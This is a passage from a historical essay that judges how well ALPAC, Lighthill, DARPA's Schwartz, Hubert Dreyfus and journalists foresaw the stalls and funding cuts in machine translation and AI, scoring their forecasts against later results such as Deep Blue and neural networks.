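S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Human translation cost $21.60 per 1,000 words and raw machine output cost $7.63, a saving of $13.97. But a reader needed 0.16 hours to read 1,000 words of the machine's version and 0.08 hours to read the human one. With readers' time valued at $10 an hour, the slower reading cost $0.80 per reader, so raw output saved money for up to 17 readers and lost money for 18 or more. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most translations, and ALPAC concluded that raw output would waste far more than it saved.

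That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. ALPAC counted every copy as a reader, although elsewhere it worried about translations that nobody read. It also assumed that raw output took twice as long to read, as Carroll had found in his own study. If raw output is instead 21% slower to read, as in the physics test, the break-even point rises from 17 readers to between 65 and 85, depending on whether "slower" refers to time or speed. On the other hand, the formula leaves out misunderstandings, which would count against the machine.

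By the same formula, free computing would have raised the break-even point only to 27 readers. The main obstacle was poor output, which cheaper computers alone would not have fixed, so ALPAC had good reason to expect no quick change. But for a single reader, raw output already saved $13 of the $21.60. ALPAC noticed this but thought too few translations had so small a readership to justify the machinery. It did not foresee that millions of individuals would one day want the gist of a web page.

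Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had reached a harsher conclusion in 1960: fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible. By high quality, he meant the standard of an average human translator, mistakes included. A logician and philosopher, he had become the first person to work full-time on machine translation in 1951, at MIT, and had since returned to Jerusalem, so he too was a former practitioner. He asked how a machine would translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child who has lost a toy box. A human reader takes "pen" to mean a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. He argued that grammar and a dictionary weren't enough to work this out, because the translator also has to know how big things are. Since almost any fact could matter in some sentence, the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical."

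People still working on the problem saw the same obstacle. Victor Yngve, who ran the MIT project, wrote in 1964 that the field had come up against a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it was translating. He told ALPAC he was sure that fully automatic translation would come one day, but that nobody could say when. His project had received more than $900,000, so he had a reason to sound hopeful. But he and Bar-Hillel agreed about the difficulty and differed only on whether it was permanent, and Yngve was right that it wasn't. Neural translation systems now usually choose the right sense of "pen" in a story like Bar-Hillel's, and they learned what they needed from enormous amounts of text, without anyone having to write the encyclopedia.

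Hutchins (2014) reports that many people condemned ALPAC as biased and short-sighted, but he agrees that the translations were poor and that ALPAC was right to be sceptical. He criticises the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian documents, and ignoring other languages and the needs of business. He also puts government spending nearer $12 million to $13 million than ALPAC's much-repeated figure of $20 million, which included conferences, research in Britain and ALPAC's own costs. Much of the Air Force's share also seems to have gone on computer equipment.

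Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found that only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins 2001) recounts that much of the later research went into systems that relied on human help and into tools for translators, which ALPAC had recommended. In 1970 the US Air Force installed Systran, an automatic system, and the Commission of the European Communities followed. One of the four garbled samples that ALPAC printed probably came from a forerunner of Systran. ALPAC's forecast that high-quality translation was not in sight held for decades. Its forecast about useful translation held for only about four years, since the Air Force evidently had a use for rough output.

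### Lighthill's survey of AI

James Lighthill was a mathematician known for his work on fluid flow who held Newton's old chair at Cambridge. The Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of British university science, asked him for an independent view of AI because it was receiving more and more applications under that name. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described his report as how AI appeared to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. The SRC published it early in 1973 with several replies, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reprints them all.

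Lighthill was an outsider, but he wasn't independent of his client, the SRC. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that the SRC seems to have worried about the cost of the American computers that the two main British groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted to buy. He cites the historian Jon Agar, according to whom Lighthill received quite a strong steer about what the SRC expected him to find.

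Lighthill thanked about fifty people for their published work, letters or conversation. They included McCarthy, Minsky and Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group. Michie objected that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work but had not asked for their opinions.

Much of the gloom in the survey nevertheless came from people in the field. Lighthill wrote that most AI workers "confess to a pronounced feeling of disappointment" with the previous 25 years, but he didn't say who had confessed, so nobody can check. Respected scientists had also told him in letters that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill took the outside view, compared these claims with the results of earlier predictions, and was right to discount them. His forecast was better than those the insiders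 gave him that year, though he may have quoted the boldest letters he received.

Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered work meant to replace people in practical tasks such as reading printed characters or assembling products. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, which tested models against data from neuroscience and psychology. Category B was supposed to connect the two. Lighthill also called it "building robots", and by a robot he meant any device or program that imitated a human ability without doing a useful job, such as a program that played chess or talked about toy blocks. He found respectable but disappointing progress in Categories A and C, and far less in B. Because B had failed to connect the other two, he doubted that AI was a single field.

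He blamed the disappointments mainly on the combinatorial explosion. When a program solves a problem by trying out possibilities, the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. If each chess position offers about 30 legal moves, there are about 900 ways to play the next two moves and about 729 million to play the next six. Faster computers barely help, because a machine 30 times as fast can look only one move further ahead.

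Lighthill argued that programs escaped the combinatorial explosion only when people gave them heuristics, rules of thumb drawn from human experience of the particular problem. A heuristic for chess is no use in chemistry, so programs could do well in narrow areas, but a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". He applied the same argument to Terry Winograd's program about toy blocks, which had revived many researchers' hopes. Even on a large computer, it could only just manage a slow conversation about a table top, and he thought the explosion would defeat any attempt to cover a much wider subject.

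He predicted that over the next 25 years AI would split, with automation moving closer to engineering and brain research closer to psychology and neurobiology. Both would make substantial progress. General-purpose robots would continue to disappoint people, and work on them would lose prestige and then funding. He refused to make predictions beyond the end of the century, so the last column of the table tests his reasoning rather than his forecast.

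| What Lighthill expected | By 1997 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No general system that can learn and use a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century | Right | Large language models fit the description fairly well |
| Programs succeed when people build in detailed knowledge of the subject | Right for expert systems and chess; wrong for speech and handwritten digits | Mostly wrong, since general methods trained on huge amounts of data often do better |
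| AI splits up and its parts join neighbouring fields | Partly right; IBM's speech researchers did not call their work AI, but the expert-system boom revived the name | Reversed, since similar neural networks now handle language, images and speech |
| Work on general-purpose machines loses prestige and then money | Right in Britain until 1982 and more widely after 1987; wrong about the boom in between | Wrong |

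The prediction in the first row deserves the most weight because it was the clearest and the one that AI's enthusiasts disputed. Lighthill also understood chess well. In 1972 the best programs played like good club players, and he wrote that the computer contributed speed while people contributed the intelligence, in the form of a hand-made formula for judging positions. IBM's Deep Blue used much the same combination to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, a victory Lighthill had not forecast.

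His technical judgements about learning were poor. He thought machines could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, like the ten digits, and that reading handwriting was "completely out of reach". The dictation software and cheque-reading network of the 1990s proved him wrong on both. He had assumed that people would have to write down the knowledge machines used.

### The field's replies

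In June 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. The SRC printed four written replies to Lighthill's report, by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, the computer scientist Roger Needham, Michie, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to the study of the mind. McCarthy replied separately in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

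McCarthy, Michie and Sutherland attacked Lighthill's three categories, and on this they were largely right. Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, which asks what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. McCarthy said that AI's main scientific task was to study problem-solving independently of both useful applications and the brain. He pointed out that a chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics, not to connect aircraft design with the study of birds. Lighthill had judged basic research only by its contribution to automation and brain science, so he could hardly have found it successful on its own terms.

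But a field can have a sensible aim and still make little progress towards it. Michie admitted that the science he wanted, the equivalent of aerodynamics, was "at a primitive stage". Sutherland and Michie also pointed to by-products such as new programming languages. Needham, who broadly agreed with Lighthill, replied that many of the ideas were older or had come from elsewhere. One of Sutherland's "recent" insights was that a program can't finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it considers the meaning, and Needham had first come across that idea sixteen years earlier.

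McCarthy and Sutherland both said, correctly, that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion all along, but the researchers had not solved it. Sutherland's better point was that nobody could yet know how far good heuristics would reduce the problem. McCarthy added that how to represent knowledge in a program was itself the central research question, so it made no sense to treat the need for knowledge as a disappointment. Lighthill had cited automatic landing systems as an example of something that worked without AI. McCarthy replied that those systems relied on radio signals and a clear runway. He said a machine would need AI to land on an unmarked dirt strip with cows on it or to drive a car in ordinary surroundings, and later work on self-driving cars supported his view.

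The defenders' forecasts were weaker. Sutherland, who admitted he was no expert in the field, thought progress was speeding up, and his main evidence was new programming languages such as PLANNER. McCarthy listed PLANNER among the general schemes that had led people to publish predictions that failed. McCarthy had bet the chess master David Levy, whom Lighthill had listed among his informants, £250 that a computer would beat him by 1978, and lost. He had also expected master-level chess to need programs that recognised patterns of play, but Deep Blue relied mainly on search. One prediction for which McCarthy gave no date looks better now. He wrote that people would keep inventing general schemes for intelligence and that one of them would most likely prove adequate in the end.

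McCarthy thought Lighthill had missed his target, but he also published serious criticism of his own colleagues. He wrote that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and he judged the field only "moderately successful".

The British replies quite closely match their writers' interests. Michie used his to ask for an American computer. Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the same Edinburgh department, sided with Lighthill, and Bushell describes friction there over administration and access to machines. Sutherland, at the rival centre in Sussex, wrote that much British work was about seven years behind the American laboratories, a claim Michie rejected. But Sutherland also advised against immediately spending a large sum such as £1 million, which is hard to explain by self-interest. Needham warned that it would be disastrous to conclude either that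 AI was bad and deserved no support or that it was good and deserved special access to money.

The British funders came close to the first of those mistakes. Chilton Computing describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the SRC that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme began with a meeting in September 1982.

### Schwartz at DARPA

Nobody commissioned Schwartz to write a report. He was a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University who had designed a programming language and worked on how robots can find a path between obstacles. When he arrived at DARPA, he was close to AI but had no stake in expert systems, which he regarded as little more than clever programming. He thought DARPA should look for technologies that were about to take off, and he did not believe AI was one of them, so he cut its funding.

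That belief amounted to a forecast without a date. Schwartz was broadly right about expert systems, but less so about AI as a whole, given later progress in speech recognition and self-driving vehicles.

Schwartz's view contrasts with that of Ron Ohlander, who in 1984 put the chances of DARPA sacrificing a programme again at "nil". Both men managed AI money at the agency, so both were insiders by the usual definition. But Ohlander was describing a programme he helped to run, while Schwartz had inherited it and had no earlier promises to defend. A person's history with a budget may affect a forecast as much as control over it does.

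### Did the reviewers make their own forecasts come true?

Lighthill acknowledged that the SRC's decisions could strongly influence the future of AI in Britain, and he predicted that lost prestige would lead to less funding. British funding then fell sharply, but he had helped to cause this, so that part of his forecast is not evidence that he judged AI well.

If funders cut a field after nine in ten negative reviews, whether or not the field was stuck, bad reviewers' forecasts of falling funding would come true as often as good reviewers' forecasts. No one could then tell from a cut whether the reviewer had judged the field well.

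ALPAC's sponsors worried about a similar effect. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's committee on science and public policy, reported a fear that people who read only ALPAC's report might also end support for computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers. Pierce therefore added a request for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for that research, more than the roughly $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation and related work.

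One way to separate a reviewer's judgement from the effect of the funding cut that followed is to look at work that kept its funding. If that work soon did what the reviewer had called out of reach, he was wrong about the technology, and the cut may have hidden his mistake. If it stalled where he had predicted, he was probably right.

| Reviewer | Work that escaped the cut | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
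| ALPAC | Research in Canada, France and Germany; Systran | Rough translations that people could use, and good ones of narrow material such as Canadian weather bulletins, but no high-quality translation of general text for decades |
| Lighthill | American AI, which Michie put at twenty or more times the size of the British effort | Expert systems and much stronger chess programs, but no general problem-solver before 2000 |
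| Schwartz | DARPA's speech research; expert systems inside companies | Usable dictation by the late 1990s; expert systems stayed in use but were costly to maintain |

On this test, ALPAC and Lighthill were right about the main technical limits of their time. American researchers had far more money than the British and still didn't build the general-purpose machine that Lighthill doubted could be built. DARPA cut its support for leading laboratories in the 1970s, which weakens the comparison. But if Haigh is right that American AI kept growing in those years, the cuts weaken it less than they seem to.

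The test is weaker for the other two reviewers, ALPAC and Schwartz. According to Hutchins, ALPAC had a great impact in the Soviet Union and Europe, so researchers abroad were not fully protected from its effects. Schwartz's office did not choose its cuts at random, and managers tend to spare work that is already going well, so the success of speech recognition doesn't show that expert systems would have failed with more money.

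ALPAC sped up a decline in American machine-translation research that had already begun, if unevenly. Before it reported, the projects at Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and the Georgetown project had received no funding after 1963. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, cut its spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, although it spent more than $2 million in 1964. Similarly, the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, before DARPA stopped its new spending on AI, so Schwartz's cuts can't have caused that part of the bust.

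None of these comparisons can show whether a cut delayed progress everywhere. The next big advance in machine translation came in the late 1980s, when researchers at IBM trained a statistical program on the English and French versions of Canadian parliamentary debates. They had come from speech recognition, so the loss of government money for machine translation had not stopped them. With steady funding, someone might have tried the idea earlier, but the method needed far more digital text and computing power than the researchers whom ALPAC reviewed in 1966 had.

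## How well did philosophers forecast stagnation?

ALPAC and Lighthill judged AI mostly by its results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, did the same in 1965, but he also had a theory of why the results were poor. Much of what he wrote about the programs of his day has held up, but his claims about computers in general have not. His admirers and critics are often talking about different parts of his work.

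Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Hubert as a philosophical consultant to evaluate the AI work that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were leading. Hubert Dreyfus gave a talk there in August 1964, and RAND published a written version in December 1965 with a notice that the opinions were his own.

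### Early success, then difficulty

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same pattern in four areas of research:

- Game playing: Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs had barely improved in nine years.
- Problem solving: in 1957 a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work of logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, could do simple puzzles, but by 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were unsolved.
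- Translation: mechanical dictionaries worked by 1954, but about $16 million of research later Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first one, called the outlook for high-quality translation "grim".
- Pattern recognition: programs could read hand-printed letters, but usually only by looking for features that a programmer had picked out for them.

Dreyfus measured these failures against the researchers' own forecasts. In 1960, for example, Herbert Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing so by 1963.

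Dreyfus argued that people get around these difficulties with abilities that programmers had not captured in rules. He called one of them fringe consciousness, the background awareness that draws our attention to something without our examining everything in turn. Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, then worked through possible moves. A program could work through the moves, but Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed the rook.

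Another ability was telling the essential parts of a problem from the inessential ones. To help a program plan its logic proofs, Newell, Shaw and Simon sorted its twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that this sorting was the part that took insight, and that the researchers had done it themselves.

He also thought people could tolerate ambiguity, making a word only as precise as the situation requires. Whether a chess piece is in "danger" depends on what defends it, who is ahead and who is attacking, and judging those things partly depends on which pieces are in danger. A program that needed an exact definition of "danger" would therefore end up with a circular one.

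Everyday life is even harder for a program to handle. Someone betting on a horse can usually rely on its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, but if it skipped some, it would occasionally miss the decisive one.

Dreyfus's forecast was loose. He wrote that the slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near", and that only experiments could show how far faster machines and better programs would push it back. Twenty pages later he wrote that current difficulties suggested the boundary "is near". He gave no date. He forecast a stall in what AI could do, but he did not predict an AI winter in which funding would end. He thought the long history of alchemy showed that people can always justify continuing research that has had an early success.

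### The assumptions behind the optimism

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) extended the argument to the decade from 1957 to 1967. He split the decade into two phases of about five years, one in which researchers tried to copy the steps of human thought and one in which they sought intelligent results by any method. He found early success and then trouble in both. He also reported that Newell had by then retired the General Problem Solver.

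He wanted to know why researchers stayed optimistic, and he blamed four assumptions:

1. The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as switches.
2. The psychological assumption is that the mind processes pieces of information according to rules.
3. The epistemological assumption is that people's knowledge and behaviour can be written down as formal rules, even if people don't consciously follow them.
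4. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense on its own.

Dreyfus rejected all four. Drawing on philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that people know what is relevant because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in a situation.

Oettinger, who had by then served on ALPAC, observed in the book's preface that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of insurmountable barriers rather than as normal for a very hard problem. This inference is the weak point in the empirical half of Dreyfus's argument, because progress would be slow in either case.

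### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who helped run MIT's robot project, wrote the fullest rebuttal of Dreyfus. His draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), separated three claims: that AI has a limit in principle, that it was stagnating, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. Papert attacked all three with some venom, remarking that his maiden aunt Agatha held the same opinions and expressed them just as well.

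One complaint was that Dreyfus's evidence was old. He took most of the programs he discussed from an anthology published in 1963, so he would naturally see early successes and little since. The complaint is largely fair. About a quarter of the roughly forty works he listed are that anthology or chapters in it, although he also used RAND reports from 1962 and 1963 and a 1964 review of translation research.

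Papert's best objection was that even if the programs had failed because their computers were too limited, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. He accused Dreyfus of never considering this, which was a little unfair, since Dreyfus had left the effect of faster machines to be settled by experiment. But Dreyfus had not taken the possibility very seriously either. Muehlhauser notes that a modern smartphone, the Samsung Galaxy S6, is 2.9 million times as fast at arithmetic as the IBM 704, which ran one of the early chess programs Dreyfus discussed.

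Papert also disputed the claim that digital machines can handle only definite information. He wrote that the letter x is definite as a symbol, but the number it stands for may be indefinite. Similarly, neural networks store exact digits that can represent degrees of similarity or likelihood.

Papert's memo refuted some of Dreyfus's accusations. As an example of myth-making, Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1959 claim that chess machines could match master play into the middle game. Papert pointed out that Wiener had added in the next sentence that when the machines go wrong they "will go very wrong and commit absurdities".

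Papert's flat denial that AI had stagnated was less convincing. He compared AI to aviation, where specialists on particular problems had replaced inventors who built whole aeroplanes, and an amateur might mistake that change for a standstill. The comparison was reasonable, but it didn't show that the specialists were getting nearer to translation or ordinary conversation, and for decades they made slow progress on both. Papert was right that digital computers were far from their limit. But he also mocked "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, an idea close to the neural networks that eventually helped computers advance further.

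### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus's remarks about chess are usually misreported. *MacHack Attack*, an online article on the history of computer chess, says he asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old. His actual statements, from 1965, were about the past and present. He wrote that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 1960, and that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

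In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The program won in 37 moves, according to the game list in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. The newsletter of SIGART, the ACM's AI group, printed the game with the remark about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not a prediction.

Dreyfus was right about that sentence. But he had also put chess among the activities that digital computers could handle only "to a small extent", and had written that significant developments in chess would have to wait for an entirely different sort of machine. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, he was conceding that machines could reach ordinary human competence, and it was hard to see why optimists were deluded. If he said yes, his way of locating the limits of digital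 computers had failed.

Dreyfus's loss to the chess program proved little, since he called himself a "rank amateur". What he wrote about the program in 1972, five years later, is more damaging. He said it had lost all its tournament games in the past two years and seemed to have reached "saturation", as one would expect from the limitations of digital computers. Deep Blue refuted this forecast in 1997.

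Chess experts forecast no better. Adriaan de Groot, a chess master and psychologist, said in 1964 that he had little hope of substantial improvement in chess programs, and another master, Eliot Hearst, thought the MIT program's results gave de Groot no reason to change his mind. Insiders could be just as wrong by being too optimistic. Donald Michie wrote in 1968 that machines could already play chess "at championship level".

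### Rules, digital computers and neural networks

In the most precise version of his forecast, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and said which of them digital computers could manage, but he gave no date.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | Forecast in 1965 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative, where meaning and context don't matter | Word-by-word dictionaries, memory games | Programmable | Right |
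| Simple formal, with clear rules and few enough possibilities to calculate | Checkers, simple logic, reading a typed page | Programmable | Right |
| Complex formal, with clear rules but too many possibilities | Chess, go | Programmable only to a small extent | Wrong; programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best go players in 2016 |
| Non-formal, with no complete rules | Translation, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | "totally intractable" | Largely right for hand-written rules, wrong for neural networks |

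Muehlhauser defends the last forecast by arguing that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one running symbolic, rule-based programs. That reading fits Dreyfus's arguments, nearly all of which are about explicit rules and step-by-step search, but it doesn't fit his conclusion. He wrote that machines able to do non-formal tasks "could not be digital computers", and he looked forward to "non-digital automata". He had even considered simulating the brain on a digital computer, which he granted was possible in principle but dismissed in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. His case against rule-based programs was good, but it didn't support his conclusion about digital computers in general.

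The narrower reading doesn't rescue his view of chess either, since Deep Blue combined search with a formula that people had written.

Dreyfus also came close to the idea of learning features from examples, which would later undo the broader claim. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser had written that the most important kind of learning was still untouched, because no program could work out for itself which features to look for. Dreyfus noticed that a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler did generate and test its own features, and he conceded that the problem was "partially soluble". Then he dismissed mechanical recognition as rigid brute force. Neural networks later became very good at reading, speech and translation by learning their own features.

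Today's language models do much of what Dreyfus said rules could not do. They pick out what matters from the context, as translation systems now do with Bar-Hillel's toy box example. Dreyfus was right that a program would need this ability to handle ordinary language, but wrong that no digital computer could have it. The models also count against his 1972 argument that intelligence requires a body, because they have none. His defenders could answer that the models learned from text written by people with bodies.

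When neural networks came back into fashion in the 1980s, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus reconsidered AI in a 1988 article in *Daedalus*. They described two schools, one that modelled intelligence as logic and problem solving and one that modelled it as statistics and learning. They were more sympathetic to the second, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared people's sense of what resembles what. That might take something like a whole organism living in a human culture, so they thought networks had a very long way to go. Hubert Dreyfus kept these doubts when he reissued his book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

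"A very long way" is hard to score. About thirty years passed before networks could hold a fluent conversation, which might qualify. But they learned to do it without being organisms or having an upbringing, by training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so his reason for expecting a long wait looks mostly wrong.

### Two later verdicts

Muehlhauser read the 1965 paper expecting to agree with its critics, but concluded that it was largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He acknowledged that he had not checked it thoroughly and could not know how he would have judged it without fifty years of hindsight. He also published his verdict in 2016, before large language models had shown how much a digital computer could do with ordinary text, though it still stands for the AI of the 1960s.

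Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reached a similar view in *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions* (2014), which examined five well-known cases. They treated Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no background in AI, which made his accuracy more impressive to them. They thought he went wrong by pushing his claims to extremes and by not foreseeing that researchers would invent new methods. They were too quick to call him uninformed, given his work for RAND and his brother's job there, but they seem right that he was overconfident.

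Another of their five cases was John Searle's Chinese room, an argument from 1980 that people sometimes list among the pessimistic predictions about AI. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, so well that people outside think a native speaker wrote his answers. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, Searle argued, so running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle assumed that the program succeeds, so whether AI stalls doesn't affect his argument, and it should not count as a hit or a false alarm.

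### Do philosophers forecast better than computer scientists?

A press article reported that Armstrong's research suggested philosophers had predicted AI more accurately than sociologists or even computer scientists. Supporting that claim would require a fair number of forecasts from each profession, all with dates that had already passed and scored the same way.

The collection of published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined can't be used to rank professions as forecasters. Of its 65 forecasts by individuals, 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists, and 23 from one series of interviews. Its compilers had drawn partly on their own social networks. Most of the forecast dates were still in the future, and the early ones that had passed could show only that the forecasters had been too optimistic. A ranking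 would also favor anyone who, like Dreyfus, declined to give a date, because no date could pass and prove them wrong.

In an online discussion of the article, Armstrong said he would have put the claim differently. He said there were some good philosophical arguments about AI, while predictions of when it would arrive seemed uniformly ungrounded. He added that he would not praise philosophical arguments in general, and cited those based on Gödel's theorem as a cautionary example. His example of a good argument was by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist. The article seems to have turned his remark about philosophical arguments into a claim about philosophers.

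### One philosopher and his profession

Dreyfus's knowledge of AI research was uneven. He had read Newell and Simon's reports closely enough to spot where a person's recorded reasoning departed from the program's. In one case the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which the General Problem Solver could not do. He was much weaker on computation. He wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves", and Huston Smith, another MIT professor, repeated this as a fact. Papert estimated that a checkers player has about seven legal moves on average. That makes some 80,000 trillion possible sequences of twenty moves, and a machine checking a million a second would need about 2,500 years to explore them all.

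By 1972 Dreyfus had better help. In the acknowledgments of his book that year, he thanks several critical readers for weeding out mistakes. They included Oettinger, the chess programmer Burton Bloom and, despite the hostility Dreyfus had met at MIT, Papert.

Other philosophers of the time give little reason to think the profession forecast stagnation well. Dreyfus complained in 1965 that their discussions had been "remarkably out of touch" with research. Hilary Putnam, Michael Scriven and Paul Ziff, he wrote, took it for granted that robots would one day behave just like people, and asked only whether such robots would be thinking. Scriven told a meeting in 1959 that machines were "already capable of a good game" of chess. Moralists and theologians, on the other side, said that no machine would ever love or make a moral choice, but didn't define what sort of machine they meant. Few of these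 people forecast a stall. In 2020 Luciano Floridi predicted another AI winter, but two or three cases sixty years apart are too few to judge the profession's record.

Dreyfus had more in common with Bar-Hillel, who also knew the programs he criticised and went too far in saying what computers could never do.

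## Did journalists foresee the busts?

Journalists gave almost no warning of the cuts of the 1970s. A few printed warnings before the bust of the late 1980s, but doubts in the press peaked only after companies had begun to fail. Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel could judge programs from technical reports, but most journalists depended on interviews and demonstrations, so the forecasts they printed usually came from someone else. A reporter who talked to enough people might still have seen trouble before any one of them admitted it.

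### *Life* magazine and Shakey

Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970) introduced readers of *Life* to a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The robot's makers spelled its name Shakey. Darrach wrote that he had watched it look for a block on a platform too high for its wheels, push a ramp against the platform, roll up and knock the block off. He added that, with the right equipment, it could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth.

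Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "from three to eight years" and reach genius level a few months later. Other researchers told Darrach that this was too soon, and many estimated 15 years, but he reported that all of them expected such a machine.

Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying the quotations, and said years later that Darrach had made up the forecast. Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of Shakey, said the laboratory had been changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and had demonstrated nothing to him. Muehlhauser, who collected these denials, also lists plain errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

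Part of Raphael's complaint can be checked. The robot history site cyberneticzoo, on its page *Shakey*, dates a test with a box, a ramp and a platform to October 1969. The command typed in that test was almost word for word the one Darrach printed. SRI finished the first version of the robot in late 1969 and the second by the end of 1971, which fits Raphael's account of a changeover in between. Darrach probably described a real experiment that he had not seen.

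The Minsky quotation is harder to settle. Minsky had an obvious reason to disown it once it looked foolish. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that view dates from 1981. In 1967 he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was optimistic but far longer than the quotation's three to eight years. Because the wording is disputed, the forecast shouldn't count for or against him.

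Darrach's sample of researchers also looks unusually optimistic. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists in or near the field, only 27% of respondents expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years. Darrach either met mainly optimists or left out most of the others. He did mention people who thought talk of independent machines was "cybernetic hoopla", but described most of them as engineers preoccupied with hardware.

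Darrach's article was more accurate about the present than about the future. He reported that computers translated badly, struggled to tell spoken words from noise and could not learn by reading a book. Seymour Papert told him it took a page of instructions to explain to a machine that Mary, who had a little lamb, had not eaten it for lunch. The field then got stuck on these problems, but Darrach treated them as the next ones to be solved.

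Within a few years ARPA had cut its support for leading laboratories, and newspaper readers would have had little warning. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the summaries of *New York Times* articles from 1956 to 1986 and found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first from 1977. Another 247 mentioned robots, so the search for "AI" may have missed some relevant articles. If Haigh is right that there was no first winter, the newspaper missed little, but Darrach's forecasts were still far too early.

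### The business press and the company failures

Reporters came back to AI in the early 1980s. In *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of that decade, Phillips writes that Feigenbaum and McCorduck's 1983 book about Japan's Fifth Generation project gave them a subject they thought was real. Feigenbaum was not a neutral source, since he had co-founded Teknowledge and the company that became IntelliCorp, two of the four best-known expert-system firms.

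The table compares articles that Phillips cites, and one *New York Times* passage that Fast and Horvitz reprint, with what was happening at the companies. Lisp Machines Incorporated (LMI) and Symbolics were the two start-ups that came out of MIT's AI laboratory.

| Date | In the press | At the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1985 | *Financial World* warns against reliving the hype of the 1950s; the *San Francisco Chronicle* calls AI out of favour with venture capitalists | LMI raises $18.1 million more in venture capital by November |
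| Summer 1985 | *Business Week* reports that "the cash is flowing"; the *Chronicle* lists AI among the likeliest areas for fast growth | LMI, unprofitable since 1980, is losing market share to Symbolics |
| Early 1986 | *Business Week* calls AI "hot"; the *Wall Street Journal* reports rising share prices but notes that some analysts advise wariness | Teknowledge goes public at 81 times its annual operating earnings |
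| 1987 | In February the *Journal* sees tension at start-ups in the resignation of the Carnegie Group's president | LMI files for bankruptcy on 1 April; Symbolics lays off staff |
| 1988 | The *New York Times* describes a "retrenchment" and "setbacks" | Teknowledge loses $10 million on revenue of $14 million |
| July 1990 | The *Journal* reports slow growth and big cutbacks | IntelliCorp has already had its last profitable year |

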